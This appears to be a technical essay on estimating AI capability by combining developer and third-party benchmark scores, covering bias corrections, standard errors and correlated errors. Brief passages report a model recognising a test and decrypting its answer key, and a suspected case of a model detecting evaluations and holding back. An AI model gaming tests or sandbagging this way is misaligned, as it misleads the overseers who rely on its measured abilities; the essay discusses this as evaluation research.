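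GPQA Diamond is also an easy case. It is multiple-choice and needs no elaborate harness, so developers and third parties have few settings to disagree about. It also leaves less and less room for inflated scores, since CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 96%. The gaps between developer and third-party scores could be much larger on a test where the model writes software over many steps.

### A larger set of pairs

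Donahue (2026, *Close, But How Close?*) collected 194 matched pairs of developer and third-party scores. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The study found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers.

The scores come from three databases. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, and 2,315 from LLM Stats, which collects developers' own figures. Epoch AI supplied another 353, about half from developers. The databases use different names for the same models and benchmarks, so a language model matched the names. When it was less than 85% confident about a match, the project repeated the question three times and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed.

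Each pair then went through checks on the model, the benchmark and the method of testing.

| Tier | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| Gold | The model, benchmark and method all match |
| Silver | One of the three is uncertain |
| Bronze | The two sides used different methods |
| Excluded | The model or the benchmark is different |

The project flagged a pair separately if its gap was more than three standard deviations from the average gap for its benchmark. This guards against typing errors, but it can also set aside real cases of extreme overreporting.

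The 194 pairs cover only 0.15% of the about 130,000 possible combinations of 447 models and 291 benchmarks, and only 15 benchmarks have enough pairs for a useful comparison. Developers rarely help fill the gaps. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

SPAR acknowledges that models with both kinds of score may not be typical of the rest, and that using a single language model to verify the matches could introduce a systematic error. It also reports an internal audit that found 27 problems with the method. The most serious include a tendency to select reasoning versions of models, rough rules for putting scores on one scale, and an arbitrary cut-off for outliers.

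Choosing which versions to compare may matter most, since a mismatch in effort settings can look like overreporting by the developer. A weaker harness used by the third party can have the same effect, and CAISI may have one on SWE-bench Verified.

The project's figures are not fully consistent either. Its example of a matched pair is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The project calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, but it reports an average gap of 5.0 points. Both could be true only if a few very large gaps pull up the average, and the distribution is somewhat skewed in that direction. The small gap is nevertheless consistent with Epoch's results on the same benchmark.

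The 5-point average is therefore a reasonable warning about developers' scores in general, but a poor correction for any one score. If the calculation treated the pairs as independent, the interval's width implies that individual gaps vary by about 11 points around their mean. Subtracting 5 points from a new score would remove the average bias but leave most of this variation. Where enough pairs exist, an average from the same or similar benchmarks is a better correction.

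The size of a correction also depends on the score itself. Because capability follows the log-odds, a drop from 98% to 93% is more than six times as large on a capability index as a drop from 50% to 45%. If the scores in a set of pairs vary widely, averaging the gaps in log-odds and converting the result back is better.

### Biases that pairs can't detect

A matched pair reveals only the errors that differ between its two scores. If a model saw the questions during training, both scores will be too high by a similar amount, and the gap between them will still be close to zero.

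*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a way to measure this error. The evaluator builds a set of unpublished tasks that match the public ones in difficulty, then subtracts the model's score on the unpublished tasks from its score on the public ones. In one comparison of 20 models, some public scores were as much as 16 points higher than the scores on the matching tasks, which is far larger than any gap in Epoch's table. The comparison did not cover work on whole software repositories, where the difference may be larger or smaller.

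FrontierMath offers a partial check of the same kind. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, has access to most of the problems and solutions. In the original version of the hardest tier, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, including five of the held-out problems. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others, which gives no sign that access helped, although the numbers are too small to rule it out.

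Mistakes in the questions or the grading can also affect every tester's scores. In January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its grader for one problem in the hardest tier, and regrading showed that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. The tier has 48 problems, so each is worth 2.1 percentage points. Any two testers who used the same grader would have made the same error.

An analyst who has an estimate of a shared bias should subtract it from both scores. The uncertainty in that estimate then becomes part of the scores' shared error.

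### Correcting a score from a sample of reruns

The best way to correct a particular developer's score is to rerun some of the same tasks. Let x be the developer's result on a task (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and y the outsider's result on the same task. Over the whole benchmark,

mean of y = mean of x − mean of (x − y)

The developer has run every task, so the mean of x is known. The outsider can estimate the mean gap, x − y, by rerunning a random sample. Putting the two together gives what statisticians call a difference estimator:

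corrected score = developer's mean on all tasks − mean gap on the rerun tasks

Suppose a developer passes 70% of 1,000 tasks, and an outsider reruns 100 of them with these results:

| | Outsider passes | Outsider fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer passes | 68 | 6 |
| Developer fails | 3 | 23 |

The developer passed 74 of the 100 tasks and the outsider passed 71, so the mean gap is 3 points and the corrected score is 67%. The corrected score is lower than the outsider's 71% because the sample was easier than the full benchmark. The developer's pass rate was 4 points higher on the sample than on all 1,000 tasks, so the estimator subtracts 4 points from the outsider's score.

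The standard error comes from

SE² = s²(gap) × (1/n − 1/N) + s²(y) / N

where n is the number of rerun tasks, N is the number of tasks in total, s²(gap) is the variance of the gaps and s²(y) is the variance of the outsider's results. Nine of the 100 gaps are +1 or −1 and the rest are zero, so s²(gap) is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.089. At a pass rate of 67%, s²(y) is 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221. The corrected score therefore has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The outsider's 100 results alone would have a standard error of √(0.221 / 100), or about 4.7. To match the corrected score's precision without the developer's data, the outsider would need to run more than 200 tasks.

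The formula includes the last term because the 1,000 tasks are considered a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. If the target capability is performance on those 1,000 tasks alone, the term drops out and the standard error is 2.8 points.

A high correlation between the errors in two scores makes their average less reliable but their difference more precise, because subtracting the scores cancels the errors they share, while averaging does not. If two scores each have a standard error of 3 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.67, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 4.2 if the errors were independent.

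GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath show the effect in real data. The model solved six of the 48 problems in each run, including four that it solved both times. Comparing the runs problem by problem gives a difference of zero, with a standard error of about 4.2 points. An analyst who had only the two totals and treated the runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 6.8 points.

The benefit in the 1,000-task example depends on how often the two sides disagree. The results below keep the mean gap fixed at 3 points.

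| Disagreements in 100 tasks | Correlation between task results | Standard error of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.19 | 5.8 |
| 21 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.6 |

When the correlation is below about 0.5, the correction adds more noise than it removes, so the third party's 100 results give a better estimate on their own.

Prediction-powered inference, a method from machine learning, uses the same formula. It starts with a model's predictions for a large dataset and accurate labels for a small random part of it. It then corrects the average prediction for the whole dataset by adding the average difference, label minus prediction, from the small part. The developer's results correspond to the predictions, and the outsider's reruns correspond to the labels. The correction works however inaccurate the predictions are, but it becomes less precise as they get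 worse.

Some versions of the method multiply the adjustment by a number between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a multiplier of 0 leaves out the developer's results. The estimate is most precise when the multiplier equals the covariance between the two sets of task results divided by the variance of the developer's results. In the example this is 0.81, which removes 3.3 of the 4 points from the outsider's 71% and gives 67.7%. The standard error falls only from 3.2 to 3.1, so the difference estimator is good enough here. When the correlation is low, the multiplier prevents the developer's results from making the estimate worse.

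A small sample can correct a score without showing that the developer's figure was biased. The 3-point gap has a standard error of 3 points, so it could easily be chance. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 900 reruns, nearly the whole benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that 1,350 shared questions were not enough to resolve a 2.8-point gap between two different models by its criterion. The developer's uncorrected 70% has a smaller standard error, about 1.4 points, but that error does not account for bias. BLUE therefore requires the corrected score and its larger standard error.

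The method also requires the developer to share its result for every task, and to fix those results before it learns which tasks the outsider will rerun. The outsider has to choose the tasks at random. If it picks only short, cheap ones, the gap it measures may not apply to long ones, where differences between harnesses matter more. A random sample of 100 tasks is realistic. Epoch used one that size for DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath when connection errors made running the full set impractical.

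The correction also treats the outsider's set-up as the standard. If a poor harness caused the outsider's failures on all six tasks that only the developer passed, then 67% accurately estimates what the outsider would have scored on all 1,000 tasks but underestimates what the model can do. Checking for this by reading the transcripts of the nine disagreements takes little effort. A run that ended with a connection error or ran out of tokens needs repeating before anyone calculates the gap.

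The corrected 67% already includes the outsider's 100 reruns, so averaging it with the outsider's own 71% would count those reruns twice. Any external estimate combined with the 67% should come from other tests, or the calculation should include the covariance that the shared reruns create.

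## Stating how uncertain each estimate is

Subtracting an estimate's bias leaves its random error, and BLUE requires the size of that error for every estimate. Developers and third parties often publish error bars, but two bars of the same width can account for different sources of error. A capability estimate can vary for four main reasons.

| Layer of error | What could have been different | What reduces it |
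|---|---|---|
| Runs | The model's answers to the same questions | More runs |
| Questions | The set of questions, drawn from the same kind of material | More questions |
| Harness and grading | The prompt, the tools or the grader | Several harnesses or graders |
| Benchmarks | The tests that make up an index | More benchmarks, covering different skills |

If the layers are independent, their variances add up:

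SE² = SE²(runs) + SE²(questions) + SE²(harness) + SE²(benchmarks)

The capability being estimated determines which terms belong in the sum. An estimate of a model's accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond in one fixed harness needs only the first term, while an estimate of its general capability needs all four. The sum also includes the standard error of any bias correction.

Harness error is a borderline case between bias and random error. A tester who always uses the same harness makes the same error every time, which is a bias. But a reader who doesn't know the direction of that error can only treat the harness as one of many reasonable choices and add the typical difference in scores between harnesses to the standard error.

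### Runs and questions

For a test that the model takes once, with each question marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure next to every score. A score of 75% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from 69% to 81%.

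This formula covers both runs and questions. If the model answers every question K times, the two layers separate:

SE² = (V_q + V_r / K) / n

V_q measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and V_r measures how much its answers to a single question vary. For example, a model that scores 75% could have a V_q of 0.1375 and a V_r of 0.05.

| Runs per question | Standard error from runs alone | Standard error from runs and questions |
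|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

A developer who compares 16 runs will get the figure in the middle column. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this method can't detect the error that comes from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. A model that always gives the same answers has no run-to-run variation, but if it gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, its score still has a standard error of 5 points as a measure of its wider ability.

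Another mistake is to treat the 16 × 198 answers as 3,168 separate questions. That gives a standard error of 0.8 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

Related questions cause a similar problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

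Even a basic calculation of uncertainty would change how people read many leaderboards. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### The harness and the grader

Adding questions does not reduce the error from the harness. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Both used the same benchmark, so luck and the choice of questions do not explain the ten-point gap well. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, which its standard error does not cover.

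The grader matters most when the answers are open to interpretation. One of the two benchmarks Messing (2026) studied in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* was AILuminate, a safety test in which AI models judge whether answers are acceptable. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. The wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

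MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so disagreement between judges adds no variance. The questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompts for 2.7%. A small pilot with several prompts and graders is therefore worth running before deciding where to spend the budget. On AILuminate, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the usual set-up. Running every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the usual set-up.

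Messing found that standard errors calculated the usual way were 53–70% too small for the safety test and a test of political ideology, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Adding questions to a test makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows while the error from the judge stays the same, and the interval becomes less likely to contain the true value.

An evaluator can sometimes show how much a scoring choice matters by publishing the results both ways. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one with the older model's fallback answers and one without. Readers can use the set that matches the capability they want to estimate.

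### Reading three published intervals

Epoch's ECI, Anthropic's AECI and METR's time horizon all come with intervals, and each has a different meaning.

| | ECI | AECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
| Published interval | 158.91 to 164.69 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Level | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| How it arises | A statistical model of all the scores | 100 refits on random subsets of benchmarks | Refits on random samples of tasks |
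| Standard error as published | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | A factor of 1.6 |

**ECI.** Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval. Given the data and the assumptions of Epoch's model, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies inside it. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard error for Opus 5 is 5.78 / 3.29, or about 1.8 points. (Epoch's charts of individual benchmarks are different. They show one standard error on each side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time.)

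The noise that Epoch estimates for each benchmark can come from any of the four layers, so the interval covers some of each. But the calculation treats a model's departures from the curves as independent. If Opus 5 is unusually good at coding, it will beat the curve on several coding tests at once, and Epoch's method will count each result as separate evidence, making the interval too narrow.

The two models that anchor the Epoch Capabilities Index have no confidence interval. Treating the missing interval as a standard error of zero would give an anchor's score all the weight in a best linear unbiased estimate (BLUE), so analysts should not use a BLUE to combine that score with another estimate.

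Anthropic refits its index, the AECI, 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and publishes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 5, that range is 9.76 points wide. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 9.76 / 3.92, or about 2.5 points. This figure is probably much too small, as the next part explains.

The interval is also asymmetric, extending 3.4 points below the estimate of 160.73 and 6.4 points above it, which correspond to standard errors of 1.7 and 3.3. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is also longer on the upper side. BLUE uses a single standard error for each estimate, and dividing the full width of the interval by 3.92 gives the average of the two. When another estimate is far above or below, the standard error on that side is a better guide. Epoch's figure for Opus 5 is only 0.9 points higher than Anthropic's,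 which could easily be chance, so the average is safer here.

**Time horizon.** METR puts the 50% time horizon of the early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Dividing the width by 3.92 would give a standard error of 11.9 hours, and a symmetrical 95% interval around 16 hours would then start at −7 hours, which is impossible. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the conversion should use logarithms:

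SE = (ln 55 − ln 8.5) / 3.92 = 0.48

One standard error therefore multiplies or divides the horizon by e^0.48, or about 1.6. The midpoint of the interval on the log scale is 21.6 hours. This midpoint isn't METR's estimate, and METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to it.

The interval looks much wider than the other two in large part because of its units. If four ECI points nearly double the horizon, as the public data suggest, a standard error of 0.48 corresponds to a little under three ECI points. That is close to Anthropic's published 2.5, though it doesn't include the error from the conversion.

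METR (2026) computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many samples drawn from the existing data. The intervals are wide mainly because the task suite has few long tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

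The interval doesn't include every source of error. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31 long tasks, and the other times are estimates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, warns that its own intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as known. The method of analysis can also be wrong. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Mythos Preview, an error of that size would equal about half a standard error.

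### Correcting for 80% subsamples

Anthropic's 100 refits all draw on the same collection of benchmarks. In a collection of 100 benchmarks, any two subsets of 80 share at least 60, so their results will be more alike than results from two fresh sets of benchmarks. The spread of the refits therefore understates the uncertainty.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for an average. Suppose that n benchmarks each give an independent estimate of a model's capability, with variance s². The average of all n has a variance of s² / n. The average of a random subset of m of them varies around the full average with a variance of

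(s² / m) × (1 − m / n)

When m is 80% of n, this becomes (s² / 0.8n) × 0.2, which is a quarter of s² / n, so the standard error from the subsets is half of what it should be. The delete-d jackknife corrects this by multiplying the variance by the share of benchmarks kept divided by the share left out, which here is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

If the estimates from 100 benchmarks have a standard deviation of 25 points, their average has a standard error of 2.5 points. The averages of random subsets of 80 of those benchmarks would have a standard deviation of only 1.25 points.

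Anthropic doesn't state whether it corrected for this. It describes the error bars as a percentile range over the refits, which suggests that it did not. If it didn't, the standard error for Opus 5 rises from 2.5 to about 5.0 points, and the 95% interval becomes roughly 154 to 173.5. Five points is about four months of progress at Epoch's rate.

The factor of two assumes that the AECI behaves like an average of independent benchmarks, which is only roughly true. If many of Anthropic's internal tests measure similar skills, removing one at random changes little because the others remain, and doubling the interval would not widen it enough. A few hard tests may also largely determine the score of a very capable model. The refits would then cluster by which of those tests they included, and doubling the interval might stretch the upper end too far. The number of refits matters less, since with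 100 of them, random variation in the two ends changes the width by about 10%.

Anthropic could settle the question with the data it already has, either by stating whether it applied a correction or by using an ordinary bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws as many benchmarks as the full collection contains, allowing repeats, and needs no correction. Removing whole families of related benchmarks would be a harder test. Anthropic did this to check that its estimate of the change in the pace of progress was stable, but its published error bars come from the random subsets.

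### How much the choice of benchmarks matters

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index, which it revised twice in seven days in September 2026. TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, reported the results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Version of the index | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
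| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Version 4.2 added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models' scores had stopped being informative. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. The new mix of tests favored Astra, which is better than Fable 5.1 at software work in a command-line terminal and at automating workflows, but worse at knowledge work and scientific computing.

A harder set of tests will lower every model's score, so the fall in both scores is not an error in itself. The change in the gap between them is more informative. A five-point lead disappeared within a week, and five points was also the gap on version 4.3 between the two leaders and Muse Spark 1.3 in fifth place. An error bar based on repeated runs of version 4.1.1 would not have shown that the lead could disappear.

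The three gaps have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but this is only a rough guide to the error from benchmark choice. Successive versions share tests, which makes the gaps more alike than they would be on three separate indices. Artificial Analysis also raised the share of private tests from 20% to 45% to make memorised answers less useful, so some of the change in the gaps may come from removing a bias.

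Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty about the AECI comes from the selection of benchmarks. It uses the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks internally, and acknowledges that these are also a selection. Recalculating the AECI on random subsets of these benchmarks can't show how the result would differ with benchmarks Anthropic doesn't track.

The newest models have an additional problem, which is a shortage of tests hard enough to measure them. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's April dataset were below Mythos Preview's level, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for the model's large error bars. METR (2026) likewise described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated. Epoch's formulas show why easy tests help so little. On one benchmark, the noise in a score translates into an error in capability of about

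2σ / (α√(p(1 − p)))

where σ is the benchmark's noise level and α is its slope. With a noise level of 0.1 and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the error is 1.9 points at a score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%. An analyst would need about five such benchmarks at 95% to learn as much as from one at 50%. Epoch AI partly guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

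### What a missing layer does to the weights

When errors are independent, BLUE weights each source in proportion to 1 / SE². A source that reports half its true standard error therefore gets four times the weight it should, relative to the other sources.

Suppose the developer runs the model 16 times on 198 questions, and a third party runs it once on 198 fresh questions. The third party reports a standard error of 3.1 points, which covers variation across both runs and questions. If the developer reports only its run-to-run error of 0.4 points, BLUE gives the developer 98% of the weight and puts the combined standard error at 0.4 points. The developer's full standard error is 2.7 points, so its weight should be 57%. With the wrong weights, the combined estimate actually has a standard error of 2.6 points, more than six times the reported 0.4 points.

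The same can happen with the two estimates for Opus 5. If one ignores the difference in scale and treats the errors as independent, the published intervals give Anthropic's figure 33% of the weight. Correcting for the 80% subsamples reduces that to 11%. Epoch's interval may also be too narrow, and correcting for that would raise Anthropic's share.

An analyst who can't measure a missing layer should still add a rough value for it, because leaving the layer out assumes that its error is zero. The analyst should then test how much the answer depends on that value.

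## Estimating how far the errors are shared

BLUE requires the standard errors of the two estimates and the correlation between their errors. An analyst can't calculate this correlation directly, because each error is the difference between an estimate and the unknown true value. The analyst has to infer it from what the two estimates have in common and how far apart they usually are.

Assuming the highest possible correlation can make the combined estimate look more precise than it is. In *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, Valassi and Chierici (2013) examine how physicists combine measurements using the best linear unbiased estimate (BLUE). They show that once correlations are high, raising some of them further reduces the combined error, and that some weights are always negative when this happens.

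### How errors become shared

| Route | Error that both estimates inherit | When the errors are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions | The set happens to suit the model, or not to | Each side draws its own questions |
| Faulty answer key | The grader marks correct answers wrong | One side corrects the key or uses another test |
| Training on test data | The model remembers answers | One side uses unpublished questions |
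| Shared harness code | The same bug or limit affects every run | Each side writes its own code |
| Test detection | The model behaves differently because it recognises a test | One side's tasks look like ordinary use |
| Data from the developer | The outsider reuses scores with errors in them | The outsider runs its own tests |

Faulty answer keys can cause very large errors. The original FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in Tier 4. A developer and an outsider who both used it would have reported scores that were much too low, and no gap between their scores would have revealed the problem. Epoch AI now rescales those scores, so 60% on Tier 4 counts as full marks and 30% becomes 50%. If the true error rate were 35%, a score of 30% should become only 46%. A mistake in the correction would affect every rescaled score.

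Answers can also reach a model during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, which tests a model's ability to find obscure information online, leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. A model taking the test can find them in its search results. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A third party that runs BrowseComp with web access exposes the model to the same pages.

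Test detection is harder to trace. According to Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline, while one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, though the testers may just have measured different skills. If he is right, only the tests that the model recognised share the error, so an outsider whose tasks look realistic can still add a lot of information.

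Estimates can share errors through analysis code as well as through the harness. OpenAI now has its own version of Epoch's index, as Anthropic does, so a flaw in the fitting method could distort all three. Epoch's and Anthropic's rules for choosing scores also bias their estimates in the same direction, because both favour lucky runs. Epoch takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosts, and Anthropic draws its trend from each model's highest-scoring configuration.

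Estimates can also share errors because they reuse the same scores. Epoch uses some developer-reported scores, Anthropic uses some of Epoch's public data, and third parties borrow from each other. Epoch's list of benchmarks includes METR's time horizons and LMCA, a test of conceptual reasoning that METR used on Mythos 5.1. An analyst who treats Epoch and METR as two independent checks on a developer may be counting some of the same results twice.

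### METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

METR's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how much an outside judgement can depend on the developer. METR based it "primarily" on the 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and interview that Anthropic provided, together with background knowledge about trends and earlier models. A source that METR could not disclose also made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

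METR ran three tests of its own through Anthropic's API, with the model's reasoning visible:

- Sunlight, in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which it speeds up the training of a small language model
- LMCA, in which it reasons about conceptual arguments

Mythos 5.1 generally beat public models on these tests but was below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA, which need the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

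Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in the 212 scores would affect both assessments. The three tests are better evidence, although Anthropic may have trained the model on tasks similar to the speedrun. METR also noted that the weakness in judgement matched the impressions of the Anthropic researcher it interviewed. This match is useful confirmation if METR interpreted the test results before the interview, but less useful if the interview influenced its interpretation.

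METR received an estimate from Anthropic's staff that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and suspected that this was too high. An outsider can correct a developer's interpretation without measuring anything new, but would have to rerun some of the tests to correct the scores themselves.

### Would evaluators inside the companies help?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could reduce shared error. An evaluator who can read transcripts and training data may discover that a model had seen the answers to a test, which comparing two published scores would not reveal. But an evaluator who relies on the company's benchmarks, harness and explanations will share more of the company's errors.

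The best example so far is a study that METR began at Anthropic in August. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that an Anthropic co-founder called the study separate from the September pledge. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

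Much of the public evidence for that conclusion comes from Anthropic's own index, the AECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores have been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Combining METR's 1.9 with a growth rate that Anthropic calculated from the AECI would use the same scores twice. Anthropic employees also gave METR data, analysis and feedback, and the two who worked most closely with METR were probably the two who knew most about how Anthropic measures the acceleration.

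The access still gave outsiders new information, because the study covered unreleased models whose scores they had not seen. Shared data did not force METR and Anthropic to agree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

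The programmes that followed the pledge have produced little that an analyst could use in a combined capability estimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Such ties could give an external estimate the same bias as the developer's.

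OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with pilots by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilots focus on how models behave and whether safeguards work. Apollo, for example, is looking for signs that models subvert their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

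OpenAI also influences what the evaluators see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others. If a company chooses the evidence, an outside evaluator's errors are likely to go in the same direction as the company's, even when every item is accurate.

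In a capability estimate, only the scores that an embedded evaluator produced itself should count as a separate measurement. The rest of its work can improve the bias corrections and the list of shared errors.

### Common and private parts

To turn a list of shared errors into a correlation, write each estimate's error as a common part, c, and a private part, u:

e₁ = c + u₁

e₂ = c + u₂

If the private parts are unrelated to each other and to c, the covariance of the two errors is the variance of the common part, σ_c². The correlation is therefore

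ρ = σ_c² / (σ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the full standard errors of the two estimates.

In the earlier example of a model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond, both testers use the same 198 questions, so they share any error from the choice of questions but not the random error from their separate runs.

| Runs by each side | Standard error of each score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.73 |
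| 4 | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 0.98 |

More runs make each score more precise but also raise the correlation between their errors, because they reduce only each score's private error. With 16 runs each, the two scores are nearly interchangeable as evidence of how well the model answers science questions in general.

Real estimates have several sources of shared error, and each source may affect one estimate more than the other. The covariance a source contributes is the product of its typical effects on the two estimates. In this hypothetical example, the effects are in index points.

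| Cause | Effect on developer estimate | Effect on external estimate | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Training on test data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Test detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Private error | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The covariances add up to 3.75. Squaring and adding the effects in each column gives variances of 6.5 and 9.75, so the correlation is 3.75 / √(6.5 × 9.75), or 0.47. The effect of training on test data is the hardest to guess. The correlation would be 0.40 if that effect were zero and 0.61 if it were 2 points in both columns. Only the uncertain part of each effect belongs in the table, because the analyst has already subtracted any known bias.

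An outsider who relies partly on the developer's data needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose it gives the developer's figure a share v in its own estimate and its own tests the rest. If the errors in the two ingredients are independent, then

ρ = vσ_d / σ_ext

where σ_d is the developer's standard error and σ_ext is the standard error of the outsider's blend. With a share of 70%, a developer's error of 2.5 points and an error of 4 points in the outsider's own tests, the blend has a standard error of 2.1 points and a correlation of 0.82 with the developer's figure.

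Averaging the blend with the developer's figure gives a standard error of 2.2 points, slightly worse than the blend alone. An analyst who thought the two figures were independent would report 1.6 points. METR gave no such percentage for Mythos 5.1, and probably never used one. Publishing the result of outsiders' own tests separately would be more useful, because readers could then combine it with the developer's figure.

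### Overlapping benchmarks

Capability indices often share some benchmarks but not others. Suppose one index is the average of n₁ benchmarks and another is the average of n₂, with k in common. Each benchmark has an independent error with variance s², because a model may be unusually good or bad at that particular test. The averages have variances of s²/n₁ and s²/n₂, and each shared benchmark adds s²/(n₁n₂) to their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard errors gives

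ρ = k / √(n₁n₂)

Anthropic's AECI score for Mythos 5.1 appears to use 46 benchmarks. If an outside index had 12 benchmarks, 8 of them also in the AECI, the correlation would be 8 / √(46 × 12), or 0.34. Even if all 12 were shared, it would be only 0.51, because the smaller index would lack most of the AECI's benchmarks.

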